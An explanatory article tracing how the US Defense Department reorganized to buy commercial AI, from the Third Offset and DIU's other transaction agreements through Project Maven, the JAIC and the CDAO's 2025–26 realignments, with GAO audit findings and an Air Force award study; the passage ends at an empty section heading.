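# How the Pentagon reorganized to buy commercial AI, from DIUx to the CDAO

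## Why did the Pentagon decide it had to buy from commercial technology firms?

The United States Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, funded the research behind its own weapons for most of the Cold War. But commercial firms developed most artificial intelligence technology for civilian customers, and from 2014 onward the department set up a series of offices and programs to buy it. The Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx, later DIU) opened in Silicon Valley in 2015. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center followed in 2018, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) absorbed it in 2022. Another initiative, Replicator, tried to buy cheap autonomous drones in large numbers. Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War.

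### Who pays for research

Spin-off is technology developed for the military that later finds civilian use. The usual example is the internet, which grew out of a computer network that the Pentagon's research agency funded in the late 1960s. Spin-on is technology developed for commercial markets that the military then adopts. Internet firms, for instance, developed object-recognition software for their consumer products, and in 2017 the Pentagon began using such software on drone video in Project Maven.

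According to the National Science Foundation, the federal government paid for about two-thirds of US research and development (R&D) in the mid-1960s, and business paid for a little under a third. By the early 2020s, business paid for about three-quarters and the federal government for less than a fifth. The federal share fell because private spending grew faster, not because federal spending collapsed.

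People inside the defense world noticed early that industry's R&D was outgrowing the government's. Ashton Carter, a physicist by training, and William Perry, who had run Pentagon research in the late 1970s, wrote *New Thinking and American Defense Technology* (1990) for the Carnegie Commission on Science, Technology, and Government. They calculated that industry's R&D had quadrupled since 1960 after inflation, while federal R&D had only doubled. The Defense Department's share of national R&D had fallen from half to a third, despite the Reagan military buildup, and its share of R&D across the Western industrialized world from a third to a sixth.

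The decline was steeper in some fields, such as microelectronics. The department had been a major backer and customer of the industry in 1960. Thirty years later, cars and children's toys contained sophisticated chips, and Carter and Perry described the Pentagon as "a relatively minor player." A minor customer cannot direct what an industry makes, so it must either buy products made for others or pay for its own, which may be a generation behind.

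Carter and Perry held that for broadly used technologies, such as information technology, newer and better equipment would come from the commercial sector. They called the obstacles to getting it "purely nontechnical," meaning the government's contracting and accounting procedures, secrecy and proprietary restrictions, and specifications that only the military used. The department, they wrote, still had the habits of an organization that develops all the technology it needs. They thought it had to keep doing its own research only where the military's needs differed technically from anyone else's.

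### The argument of "Beyond Spinoff"

Carter took the subject further in a 1992 book with John Alic, Lewis Branscomb, Harvey Brooks and Gerald Epstein. *Beyond Spinoff* rejected an assumption from the decades when American industry led the world, that military research would automatically benefit civilian industry and the government therefore needed no other technology policy. It argued that spin-off had never worked well for that purpose and was at best "a weak and expensive substitute" for supporting commercial technology directly, in the words of a summary carried by the bookseller Menrva Books.

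Spin-off could be neither automatic nor free, because the military pays for a technology to get a weapon, and any civilian use is incidental. A firm that wants to sell the result to the public still has to redesign it, find a way to make it cheaply and bear the risk that nobody wants it.

Military and commercial production had also become more separate. Many commercial firms refused to deal with the Pentagon because of its specifications and procurement rules, and firms that did accept the work often kept it apart from the rest of their business. The military came to depend on a separate set of suppliers who knew its paperwork, while the fastest-moving companies had no reason to learn it. One proposed remedy was to treat a large class of technologies as "dual-use," meaning useful to soldiers and civilians alike, and to support the commercial base on which both depended. The Carnegie Commission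 on Science, Technology, and Government went further in the second edition of its report, in 1993. It estimated the acquisition system's overhead at about $50 billion a year and called for replacing the whole system with one modeled on commercial practice.

The Clinton administration tried a version of the dual-use idea in the Technology Reinvestment Project, which awarded competitive grants to industry-led teams and required the firms to share the cost. According to *The Dual-Use Dilemma* in Issues in Science and Technology, these features were well regarded, but the project was short-lived. It was a military research program that officials had also come to treat as the centerpiece of the administration's civilian technology policy and of its effort to move defense firms into civilian work, and it could not serve all three purposes.

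Carter became Secretary of Defense in February 2015. That April, he announced new partnerships with Silicon Valley in a lecture at Stanford University, according to the Department of Defense's *Carter Seeks Tech-sector Partnerships for Innovation*. In another speech published by the department, he recalled that when he started out in physics, most important technology was American and the government sponsored much of it, whereas now "the technology base is commercial."

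The continuity in Carter's views is well documented, but the claim that the 1992 book shaped the 2015 policy is an inference and should be treated with care. He had reached much the same view with Perry two years before the book appeared, and as deputy secretary from 2011 to 2013 he could see the barriers for himself. The book was also concerned in large part with rescuing American industry from foreign competition, whereas the Pentagon's concern in 2015 was its own need for American technology firms, which did not need rescuing.

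### The Third Offset Strategy

A change in the military balance turned this old argument into policy. In Pentagon usage, an "offset" is an advantage, usually technological, that makes up for an enemy's strength in something else. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a study for the research organization RAND, describes two earlier cases. In the early 1950s, the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground forces as the United States and its main allies in Western Europe. President Eisenhower believed that matching them would cripple the American economy, so he relied on the threat of nuclear weapons instead. By the mid-1970s, the Soviet nuclear arsenal had made that threat less believable. The Pentagon turned to precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft, hoping to destroy the second wave of an invading army before it reached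 the front.

This history makes the events look more orderly than they were. Nobody in the 1950s spoke of a First Offset, and because the Warsaw Pact never invaded, nobody knows whether either approach would have stopped an invasion. The Third Offset therefore rested on an unproven precedent, as Gentile and his co-authors point out.

Robert Work, a retired Marine artillery colonel, became deputy secretary of defense in May 2014 and was the main force behind the third attempt. He thought that China and Russia had caught up in precision weapons while the United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that their long-range missiles and air defenses could now keep American forces out of a region. A few months before taking office, while running a Washington think tank, he and Shawn Brimley had warned in a report on robotic warfare that the next military revolution might come from "technologies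 driven primarily by the civilian sector." He took the word "offset" from a YouTube lecture by Paul Kaminski, who had led the development of stealth.

Chuck Hagel, Carter's predecessor as secretary, made the effort official. In his *"Defense Innovation Days" Opening Keynote* that September, Hagel (2014) told an industry audience that he had asked Work to develop a third offset strategy. He said the department could not assume, as it had in the 1950s and 1970s, that it would be the only source of breakthrough technologies, because commercial firms were producing much of the change in robotics, advanced computing, miniaturization and 3D printing. On November 15 he launched the Third Offset under its first official name, the Defense Innovation Initiative. AIP's *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014) quotes him as saying that day that the Pentagon had lost "the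 ability to spur or control the development of new technologies" in the way it once did. It would now seek proposals from firms and universities it had not traditionally worked with.

Work supplied most of the strategy's content. In London in September 2015, he said it would rest on "human-machine collaboration and combat-teaming," according to Defense News' *Human-Machine Collaboration Could Be Key to Offset Strategy* (2015). Collaboration means a computer helps a person decide, for example by sorting sensor data faster than an analyst can. Combat teaming means crewed and uncrewed machines fight together. According to Brookings' *Technology and the Third Offset Foster Innovation*, the five areas he picked out also included learning machines and aids for soldiers, such as exoskeletons.

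The list was based on the theory that modern forces depend on the links between their sensors, commanders and weapons. Work believed that China and Russia now planned to win by attacking those links more than by destroying ships and aircraft one at a time. Autonomous systems with AI would give American networks the advantage by helping commanders understand the battlefield sooner than the enemy and act faster.

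The usual suppliers alone could not provide any of this. CNA's *AI and Autonomy* notes that the Pentagon had funded most of the technologies in the first two offsets, which gave it considerable control over who received them. AI was different. *Pentagon Wants Artificial Intelligence to Defeat Enemy Networks* (2016) reported Work's remarks that government research was shrinking while private firms' research was growing.

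According to the same article, this also means that products with military uses now reach the world market sooner, and rivals can buy them too. Matt Turpin, who worked for two vice chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, illustrated the loss of control to Gentile and colleagues with Teddy Ruxpin, a talking toy bear of the 1980s. The United States had blocked its export to the Soviet Union because Soviet engineers might have learned something from the electronics. Turpin said such a ban would have been pointless by the mid-2010s because China would be supplying the parts. If that is right, buying commercial technology cannot by itself put the United States ahead. It would also have to adopt the technology sooner than its rivals or use it better.

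### Was it a strategy?

Critics doubted that the Third Offset Strategy, as a list of promising technologies, was really a strategy. Hasik, writing for NDU Press (2018), judged that it remained "substantially a technology strategy", mostly about autonomy and AI, although officials insisted otherwise. A few skeptics thought it was simply an excuse for more defense spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* James Mattis, who succeeded Carter as defense secretary in January 2017, told the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs that it was not a strategy. He regarded it as a method for getting new capabilities, on which someone could later build strategies.

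Work insisted that technology is "never, never the final answer" and that every offset had been about new ways of organizing and fighting. He moved money from the services into a common fund for wargames in which officers could test new ideas, and he required anyone who used the fund to share the results. His senior panel, which brought together the services, regional commands and intelligence agencies every quarter, was meant to connect the technology to military plans.

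The critics still have the stronger argument. The earlier offsets each started from one military problem, a larger Soviet army in Europe, and settled on particular weapons to deal with it. Work's supporters agreed that the problem was China and Russia but differed over the remedy. Sometimes they named AI and autonomous vehicles, and at other times they said the choice of technology hardly mattered so long as the department invested in innovation. Gentile and colleagues concluded that the effort, at least in the short time it lasted, produced no set of capabilities that offset those of China and Russia.

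The Third Offset continued to influence Pentagon thinking after the initiative ended. Work left in July 2017, and his successor, the former Boeing executive Patrick Shanahan, chaired the senior panel only once before it stopped meeting in mid-2018. Mattis dropped the label, but the National Defense Strategy he issued in 2018 named competition between states as the main concern, listed AI and autonomy among the most important technologies, and acknowledged how much innovation came from private firms. Work regards that document as essentially the Third Offset under another name.

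He may be right, though much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. The RAND history relies heavily on interviews with Work and his colleagues, and acknowledges that it cannot show a direct link between his campaign and the 2018 strategy. Several senior officials were already moving in the same direction in 2014. The belief in commercial technology clearly survived the change of administration, as did DIUx, the office Carter had created to act on it.

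### The ordinary way of buying

Even when officials agree that the best technology is commercial, the department's ordinary process can take years to deliver it. A military service first writes a requirement, which sets out what it needs and how the product must perform, and senior officials approve it. The service then asks for a line in the budget, usually about two years before it can spend the money, and Congress has to vote the funds. Contracting officers can run a competition under federal procurement regulations and sign a contract only after that vote. An established purchase becomes a program of record, with its own continuing budget line and an office responsible for it. Because each step waits for the one before, a software product may be several versions out of date by the time it is delivered.

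A firm can also build a prototype that works and still fail to sell it in quantity. A research office may pay for the prototype even though no service has a budget line to buy the product or an office responsible for buying it. This gap in money and responsibility between a working prototype and a large purchase is known as the valley of death. Start-ups often can't survive the wait because they lack the other programs that can support a large contractor.

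Competing priorities were an obstacle, as was slow paperwork. When Work pressed the services to modernize, they worried that new technology would mean giving up brigades, squadrons and ships. Jim McCarthy, who handled the Third Offset for part of the Navy staff, told Gentile and colleagues that the Navy accepted the case for new capabilities but already had a fleet to run and procurement programs under way, which left little room for anything else unless it was willing to "stop doing something."

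## How does the Defense Innovation Unit buy from firms that avoid defense work, and does it succeed?

Ashton Carter founded DIUx in April 2015 as an outreach office in Mountain View, California, to build ties between the military and technology firms that had little to do with it. Outreach alone did not give firms contracts. In May 2016, Carter relaunched the office to test commercial products on military problems and gave it a faster way to pay for the tests. The Defense Department dropped "Experimental" from the name in 2018, making it DIU.

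From 2018, DIU's director reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. In December 2023, Congress required the director to report directly to the Secretary of Defense and made DIU responsible for coordinating the department's other work on commercial technology, according to GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025). GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

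DIU had changed course again a few months earlier, in August 2023, when its leaders announced a plan called DIU 3.0. They said DIU's prototypes had shown that commercial technology could solve military problems, but had done little to change the armed forces as a whole. DIU would now concentrate on the most serious gaps and on products the military could buy in quantity. DIU placed staff inside the regional commands, took a leading part in Replicator, and planned to leave smaller projects to the services' own innovation offices.

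### A contract outside the usual rules

DIU pays firms through other transaction agreements (OTAs). An OTA is binding, but it is not legally a procurement contract, so the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, does not govern it. Congress first allowed such agreements in 1989, temporarily and only for research by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. It extended them to prototypes in 1993, and later made the authority permanent and expanded it to cover production.

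Officials and a firm can start from a "blank sheet of paper," as GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) puts it, and negotiate their own terms. The firm does not have to build an accounting system that only the government wants, and it can bargain over who owns the intellectual property. Accounting requirements and intellectual property terms are common reasons firms refuse defense work, as is the time it takes to win a contract.

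Federal procurement ethics rules still apply to OTAs, and an OTA worth more than $5 million normally gives GAO the right to inspect the firm's records. But a firm is exempt from inspection if it has not signed any other agreement in the past year that gives the government audit access, and many of the newcomers DIU wants qualify for this exemption. A losing competitor also has less recourse than usual, because GAO generally considers only whether the agency was entitled to use an OTA.

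The conditions for a prototype award are in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. At least one of the following must hold:

- A nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes part to a significant extent.
- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
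- A senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

These conditions are looser than they look. A large weapons maker can lead a project if it brings in a nontraditional partner with a significant role. "Nontraditional" describes a firm's accounting history, so Microsoft qualifies. The definition of a prototype is also broad and includes a pilot, a business process, or a new military use of something already on sale.

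The most valuable provision for the firm lets the department give it a production contract without holding another competition, if officials chose it competitively for the prototype and it completed the prototype successfully. If the production award exceeds $100 million, a senior official must find that it is essential to national security and notify Congress.

### From problem statement to production

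A commercial solutions opening (CSO) begins when some part of the military brings DIU a problem. DIU's staff, many of whom have worked in both the armed forces and industry, check whether a commercial market for solutions exists and then publish a short statement of the problem. Firms answer with a paper of about five pages or a deck of up to 15 slides. DIU and its military partner invite the best to pitch, ask one or more for a full proposal, and negotiate a prototype agreement. After the prototype is complete, the partner decides whether to buy.

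DIU tries to keep its problem statements broad so that firms can suggest things the military had not thought of, but some are more specific than others. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call that closed in September 2026, opens with the problem that information about space and missile threats is scattered across many sources, but it also lists data rates, security standards and a maximum delay of five seconds before new data appears on screen. This level of detail is close to that of the written requirement that starts an ordinary purchase.

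An early software project is well documented because it ended in a legal dispute, which GAO decided in *Oracle America, Inc* (2018). In January 2017 an accident damaged servers belonging to US Transportation Command, which moves the military's troops and supplies. Its commander wanted to move its software to the cloud, but many programs were too old to transfer automatically. The command's team searched the department for a way to convert them, found none, and went to DIUx. DIUx agreed to help if the command paid and the call also covered similar problems at two other defense organizations.

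Twenty-one firms replied. Officials judged each reply against the problem statement, not against the others, and invited five firms to present. Four did, and officials asked two for proposals, including REAN Cloud, a Virginia company. In May 2017 an Army contracting office signed a $2.4 million agreement with REAN to move up to six programs to Amazon's cloud. In August the office added work on moving whole groups of connected systems, which raised the price to $9 million. In November the command declared that REAN had done what the agreement required.

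| Step | DIU's target | REAN Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Call open to firms | About 10 days | 12 days |
| Firm's submission to prototype award | 60–90 days | 62–74 days |
| Prototype | 12–24 months | Under 6 months for the original work; the added work was still unfinished after 8 |
| Production award | None set | 8 months after the prototype award |

REAN's award was unusually quick. GAO examined DIU's prototype awards from fiscal 2016 through 2023 and found that 85 percent missed the 90-day target, averaging about 172 days. DIU's officials kept the target but described it as an ideal that they did not expect to reach soon. A service usually waits two years or so for a new budget line, but comparing that wait with DIU's 172 days overstates DIU's speed because its partners generally already had money. They supplied more than 90 percent of the funds for its prototypes.

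### The REAN Cloud ruling

On February 1, 2018, the Army gave REAN a production agreement with a ceiling of $950 million, without a new competition. The ceiling was about a hundred times the price of the prototype and eight times the government's own estimate of the cost. Any part of the department could have placed orders under the agreement. Oracle, which had not replied to the original call, protested. The Pentagon cut the ceiling to $65 million in March and limited the work to Transportation Command, but on May 31 GAO ruled that the Army had no authority to make the award at all.

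GAO gave two reasons. First, the law allowed production without competition only if the prototype agreement itself provided for it, and REAN's did not mention production. The Army pointed to a line about "possible follow-on production" in DIUx's general announcement, but that did not meet the requirement. Second, REAN had not completed the prototype. The Army argued that the connected systems did not count toward completion, even though it had added them to the project.

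GAO rejected one of Oracle's arguments, that moving programs to a commercial cloud was an ordinary commercial service and could not be a prototype. It reasoned that nobody in the department had done it this way before and that the work was a real test. If Oracle had won this argument, much of what DIU buys might not have legally qualified as prototypes.

The case also showed that a broad problem statement, though easy for firms to answer, is a poor basis for a $950 million purchase that no other firm can bid on. The published call included mapping and data-analysis tools that Transportation Command did not want, because it also covered another organization's needs. It specified a government cloud or one on military premises, while the command wanted a commercial cloud off military premises. GAO accepted that Oracle might have competed if it had known what the Army meant to buy.

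Congress has since relaxed part of the rule. A 2022 amendment allows production without a new competition even if the request for proposals did not mention production, and a 2024 amendment lets the department make the production award separately from the prototype agreement. The firm must still complete its prototype first.

### Who receives the money

GAO found that the department committed $1.8 billion through OTAs in fiscal 2016 and more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. DIU accounts for a small part of that. GovSpend's *Other Transactions*, an analysis by a company that sells procurement data, puts the fiscal 2025 total for all federal agencies at $18.3 billion, slightly less than the year before.

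Critics object that a tool for attracting newcomers often pays established contractors. Ten recipients took about 57 percent of the $62.9 billion that the department committed through it from fiscal 2021 through 2024. Four of the ten manage consortia, which are groups of firms and universities that compete among themselves for projects, and passed most of their money on to members. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon received about $8 billion directly, or 13 percent. Their total share may be higher because traditional contractors can also join consortia. The department can't determine the full split because it has no overall data on how much nontraditional firms receive.

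The Defense Department doesn't know how many of its prototypes led to production, because it counts production other transaction agreements (OTAs), which came to about $2 billion in fiscal 2024, but not the standard contracts that follow a successful prototype. Officials also get less information about a contractor's costs under an OTA than under a standard contract. Of 18 weapon programs that the Government Accountability Office examined, ten planned to switch to standard contracts for production, partly to reduce the risk of overpaying.

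The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production OTA worth up to $21.9 billion for an augmented-reality headset for soldiers, modified from a commercial product. Hardware and software problems delayed the program, and the Army cut it back and planned a new competition.

Defense officials answer that no type of contract guarantees a good outcome, and that a well-written OTA cannot make up for bad planning. They value the freedom to work out the details of a prototype with the firm when neither side knows exactly what will work. The ten programs that planned to change contracts support a narrower claim, that flexibility is most useful while a product is uncertain and less so once the government is buying a known product in bulk. Policy has still moved toward wider use of OTAs. In March 2025 the defense secretary made them the default for programs on the department's software track, and in April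 a presidential order gave them preference in defense purchasing generally.

### What the 51 percent counts

DIU's best-known measure of success is its transition rate. GAO reported that DIU made 450 prototype awards from fiscal 2016 through 2023, worth about $1.7 billion, and that 62 of them had led to production. DIU put its success rate at 51 percent.

Sixty-two is about 14 percent of 450. The 51 percent is higher partly because it is a share of projects, and only of those in which at least one firm had finished its prototype, so it excludes projects still under way. DIU may also pay several firms to try different approaches in one project, and a single winner can make the whole project a success. The 14 percent understates DIU's success, since many of the 450 prototypes were unfinished and DIU never expected every competing firm to win.

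Neither percentage shows how much the military bought. A production contract for a handful of units counts the same as one for thousands. DIU reported that its production awards were worth more than $5.5 billion, but that is the sum of their ceilings, and REAN's agreement showed how far a ceiling can exceed any planned purchase. The rate also doesn't measure delay. Two firms finished prototypes of a small underwater drone for the Navy in 2019, and one of them received a production contract in 2023, a wait that a start-up might not have survived.

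DIU's officials considered a rate of about half reasonable for an office that takes risks. They gave the valley of death as one reason for failure, and DIU had little money of its own to help firms cross it. Congress responded by raising DIU's research and development funding from $185 million in fiscal 2023 to $983 million in fiscal 2024. Both figures include two smaller organizations that DIU absorbed. About $589 million of the 2024 funding was in a new budget line, which the department had not requested, for fielding products.

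GAO's main complaint was that DIU had no way to tell whether the new approach was working. DIU had planned to set measurable goals for DIU 3.0 by February 2024 but still had none that September. Three of its five earlier goals lacked a target or a deadline. GAO made six recommendations, mostly about setting goals and using the results, and DIU agreed with them all. In May 2025, DIU said a working group would set targets for its fiscal 2026 assessment. GAO lists all six as open and records no later progress.

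Even with better goals, a transition rate could not show whether the same firms would have sold to the military without DIU's help, because it has no comparison group.

### A test with a comparison group

*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025, *Journal of Political Economy*) examines that kind of question at the Air Force by comparing two types of small research award offered at the same time. In a conventional competition, the Air Force named the technology it wanted, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In an open competition, which it introduced in 2018, a firm could propose anything it thought the Air Force might need (details in the accepted manuscript, Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024).

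Firms that win awards are probably better than firms that lose, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. The researchers instead used a regression-discontinuity design, which compares firms ranked just above and just below the funding cutoff. Three evaluators scored each application separately, and the available budget determined the cutoff. Firms close to the cutoff should be similar apart from the award, so the award is the likely cause of any later differences in their outcomes.

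The main sample had 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award. In simplified form, the researchers estimated:

outcome = a + b₁ × won + b₂ × (won × open) + controls for rank, score and competition

Here b₁ is the effect of winning a conventional award, and b₁ + b₂ is the effect of winning an open one. For later defense contracts outside the small-business program, b₁ was −8.6 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and b₂ was 20 points. Winning an open award thus raised a firm's chance of such a contract by 11.4 points, in a sample where roughly 17 percent of firms got one. It also raised the chance of venture capital investment by about 12 points and of a patent by 8.9. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. They seemed only to make firms more likely to win further awards of the same kind, though the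 evidence for that was weaker.

The open awards did this with about $50,000 each, compared with $150,000. The 11.4-point estimate is imprecise, and the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The effect remained when the researchers looked only at the two ranks on either side of the cutoff.

Open competitions attracted younger firms and more firms from places like Silicon Valley, and this difference in applicants might have explained the result. To check, the researchers looked at 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one. Among these firms, winning an open award raised the chance of a later defense contract by about 15 percentage points, so the open format itself seems to have helped.

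The finding supports DIU's approach only indirectly. None of the awards studied came from DIU, whose prototype agreements averaged nearly $4 million. DIU also starts from a problem the military has chosen, so it falls between the Air Force's two models. The closest evidence comes from conventional competitions with looser topics. Winning one of these increased a firm's patenting more than winning a narrow one did, but the gain in later defense contracts was less certain.

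The measure of military adoption is also rough. The researchers counted any later defense contract a firm received, even for a different technology, and could not observe whether soldiers used the product. Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons, won its first government contract, an open award, in 2019 and had at least $756 million in defense contracts by the end of 2023. The Pentagon hopes for success on that scale, but most firms counted as successes in the study achieved far less.

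### New experiments in 2026

In 2026, the year the department realigned DIU and narrowed its portfolio, the unit began working on obstacles that remain even when prototype contracts are awarded faster. Its Bridge Program, launched in August, deals with access to classified facilities, slow security approval for software, and military testing. *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026) describes the first plan. A start-up often needs a security clearance to learn what the military wants but has trouble getting one before it has a contract. DIU intends to offer approved firms a low-cost prototype contract in which they share something like a product roadmap. In return, DIU would sponsor their clearances and hold them for more than a year. The agency that vets contractors would still decide whether to grant each clearance. One of its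 officials said that a new process had already cut the wait to a fifth or a sixth of what it was.

Firms also need secure rooms for classified conversations. The department plans to produce about 50 mobile ones for defense companies, according to *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies* (Harper, 2026).

DIU tried to address the missing budget line, which clearances and secure rooms do not fix, in a separate $100 million prize competition for uncrewed boats that can launch attack drones. Smith (2026) reported on the competition in July in *DIU Opens $100M Challenge for Drone-Carrying Unmanned Surface Vessels*. DIU set aside another $200 million in advance for further prototypes or production, so that a winner would not have to wait for a military service to find the money. Entries were due on August 10, tests on the water were planned for the fall, and the goal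 was to put the boats into service within 120 days.

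## How did one AI project grow into a central AI office, and has the office worked?

In April 2017, three months before he left the Pentagon, Robert Work signed a memo creating the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. In the war against the Islamic State, American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Work gave the team the narrow first task of finding software that could pick out vehicles, people and other objects in the footage and alert an analyst to them. Jack Shanahan, an Air Force general, led the team from the Pentagon's intelligence directorate.

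The project used a method from the commercial world. People marked objects by hand in many thousands of video frames, and firms used the frames to train their algorithms. Analysts then tried the software on real footage, and the firms retrained it on its mistakes. By December 2017, less than eight months after Work's memo, analysts overseas were using the first version.

The Defense Department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which later took over Maven's imagery algorithms, said they could not hold firms to the weekly deliveries the work depended on. They have since added performance measures to follow-on contracts. They also learned to give several firms small contracts and compare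 the results before buying more.

### Google leaves and Palantir stays

Google worked on Maven as a subcontractor. In April 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees told their chief executive in a signed letter that Google "should not be in the business of war," and about a dozen later resigned. Google answered that its software only flagged images for people to review, but in June managers told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Press reports put the contract's initial value at between $9 million and $15 million, a trivial sum for Google, so the Pentagon was again the minor customer that Carter and Perry had described in 1990.

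Maven survived because other firms took on the work. Palantir, a data-analysis company that had sought military and intelligence customers from its early years, built the Maven Smart System. The platform maps the algorithms' detections alongside other intelligence and the positions of friendly units, and officers can use it to pass on a possible target for a decision. In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a five-year contract for the system worth up to $480 million. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion.

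Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that military use of the Maven platform and spending on it rose sharply in 2026. The main reason was a directive from the department's leaders to make it a program of record. That would carry Maven across the valley of death, but it would also tie the department more closely to one company. Whether a rival could take over such a system depends partly on who owns the data and software. Maven officials told GAO that they had struggled to determine which rights the government needed to keep later competition possible. They held a two-day meeting on the question with lawyers, program staff and contracting officers, and still wanted more training.

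### The Joint AI Center

Maven had put commercial AI to use in months, and the department's leaders wanted the same for other problems. In June 2018 they created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), and Shanahan moved over to run it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the JAIC was to coordinate AI projects costing more than $15 million a year and run large projects of its own on problems that several services shared. It started mostly with topics far from combat, such as disaster relief, troops' health, office processes and predicting when equipment would need repair.

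The JAIC sat under the department's chief information officer, who mainly manages computer networks. The services kept their own AI budgets and did not need the center's permission to spend them. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 RAND assessment required by Congress, concluded that the JAIC had a mandate to spread AI but lacked the authority, money and visibility into other organizations' work to carry it out. The center also lacked a long-term budget commitment. In January 2021 Congress responded by having the director report to the deputy secretary and giving the center limited authority to sign its own contracts.

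### What the CDAO could order

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, ordered the creation of a successor in December 2021, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) was fully running by mid-2022. The CDAO's own history names four organizations that went into it:

- the JAIC
- the Defense Digital Service, a team of software engineers who took on short, urgent projects
- the office of the chief data officer
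- Advana, a data platform first built for the department's comptroller

*An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale* (Vincent, 2025) adds Maven to the list. The accounts differ because the department split Maven between the NGA, which took the imagery algorithms, and the CDAO, which took much of the rest.

The new office ranked higher than the JAIC had at its start, and its chief reported directly to Hicks. It wrote the department's strategy and policy on data and AI, built shared platforms, and could choose proven products for wider use. It also supervised the Defense Digital Service, but it had less authority over the chief data officer, because a 2019 law required that officer to report through the chief information officer. In her memo, Hicks therefore kept that reporting line and told the data officer to be "operationally aligned" with the CDAO.

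The CDAO could do little more than advise the military services. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026, explains that under the department's plan for the responsible use of AI, the central office writes guidance, and the services and agencies find the people and money to carry it out. The CDAO could not make the Army hire someone to apply its policies, so RAND's complaint about the JAIC still held in part.

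In November 2023 the CDAO replaced the department's separate AI and data strategies with a single document, and GAO closed an earlier recommendation as a result. The DoD Inspector General was less satisfied. Its evaluators had planned to examine the office's purchases as well as its policies, but they found that governance needed so much attention that they spent the whole evaluation on it.

### The realignments of 2025 and 2026

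On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who is also the department's chief technology officer. The office's chief no longer reported to the deputy secretary, which the Congressional Research Service calls "an effective demotion." The CDAO (2025) presented the move as a way to adopt commercial AI faster.

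In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the arrangement. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* puts Michael in charge of a group that includes the CDAO, DIU and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Hegseth named Owen West to run DIU and Cameron Stanley to run the CDAO. West later cut DIU's seven technology portfolios to three: drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs," which are networks that connect many sensors to many weapons. That autumn he took leave from DIU to work on uncrewed systems and the new Autonomous Warfare Command, and his deputy, Travis Metz, became acting director.

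Accounts differ on whom DIU's director answers to. In the official description of the overhaul, DIU is "operationally aligned" under Michael. But a department official told Vincent (2026), in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'*, that Metz reports directly to Hegseth and that DIU's position in the department is unchanged. Both may be accurate. The law has required DIU's director to report directly to the secretary since 2023, and Hicks had also used the phrase "operationally aligned" when a law prevented her from moving the chief data officer. If the phrase means the same thing here, Michael directs DIU's daily work while its director still formally reports to Hegseth. It is unclear from the published accounts who would prevail if Michael and Hegseth disagreed.

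The CDAO was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." The order did not reflect a technical advance, and Stanley said existing programs and partnerships would continue without interruption.

### Is one chain of command better?

Michael argued that the Pentagon's innovation offices had overlapping jobs and unclear authority. There was some overlap. The Air Force, for example, built a chatbot, NIPRGPT, and offered it across the department, work one might expect a central AI office to do. Michael also cut the list of critical technologies from 14 to six and kept AI on it.

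Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's second-ranking official, defended the move in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He said the office no longer has to run its own business department and can concentrate on delivering products. He also thought AI had become more prominent since the move.

Shanahan took the opposite view. When an organization no longer reports directly to the top, he said, "the message to the force is loud and clear: This isn't a priority." An office that needs the Army and Navy to cooperate has less leverage when its chief is two steps from the secretary. DIU's history partly supports him. Senior officials had reportedly found that reporting to the under secretary for research "impeded its influence," and Congress moved DIU out from under that official for a similar reason.

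The record since 2025 is not enough to decide between them, because the CDAO was losing people at the same time. Many of its leaders and technical staff left during the administration's cuts to the federal workforce, and Michael told Vincent that he was on a "recruiting binge" to replace them. The office also closed its chief technology officer's directorate, to which the department had allocated more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. An official told DefenseScoop that the closure had little effect because every other directorate has technical staff. These changes will also make it hard to tell how much the reporting line contributes if the office becomes slower or faster.

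The office's loss of transparency is easier to establish. After the renaming, its website listed only two officials, Stanley and Mapes, fewer than before. Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who was running the Maven Smart System. An anonymous source said that Colonel Molly Solsbury, whose appointment had been reported in August, no longer held the job. Savan Kong, the department's former chief experience officer, said reorganizing was normal but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail." Firms, Congress and the troops who use the software need to know whom to hold responsible.

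### Buying general-purpose models

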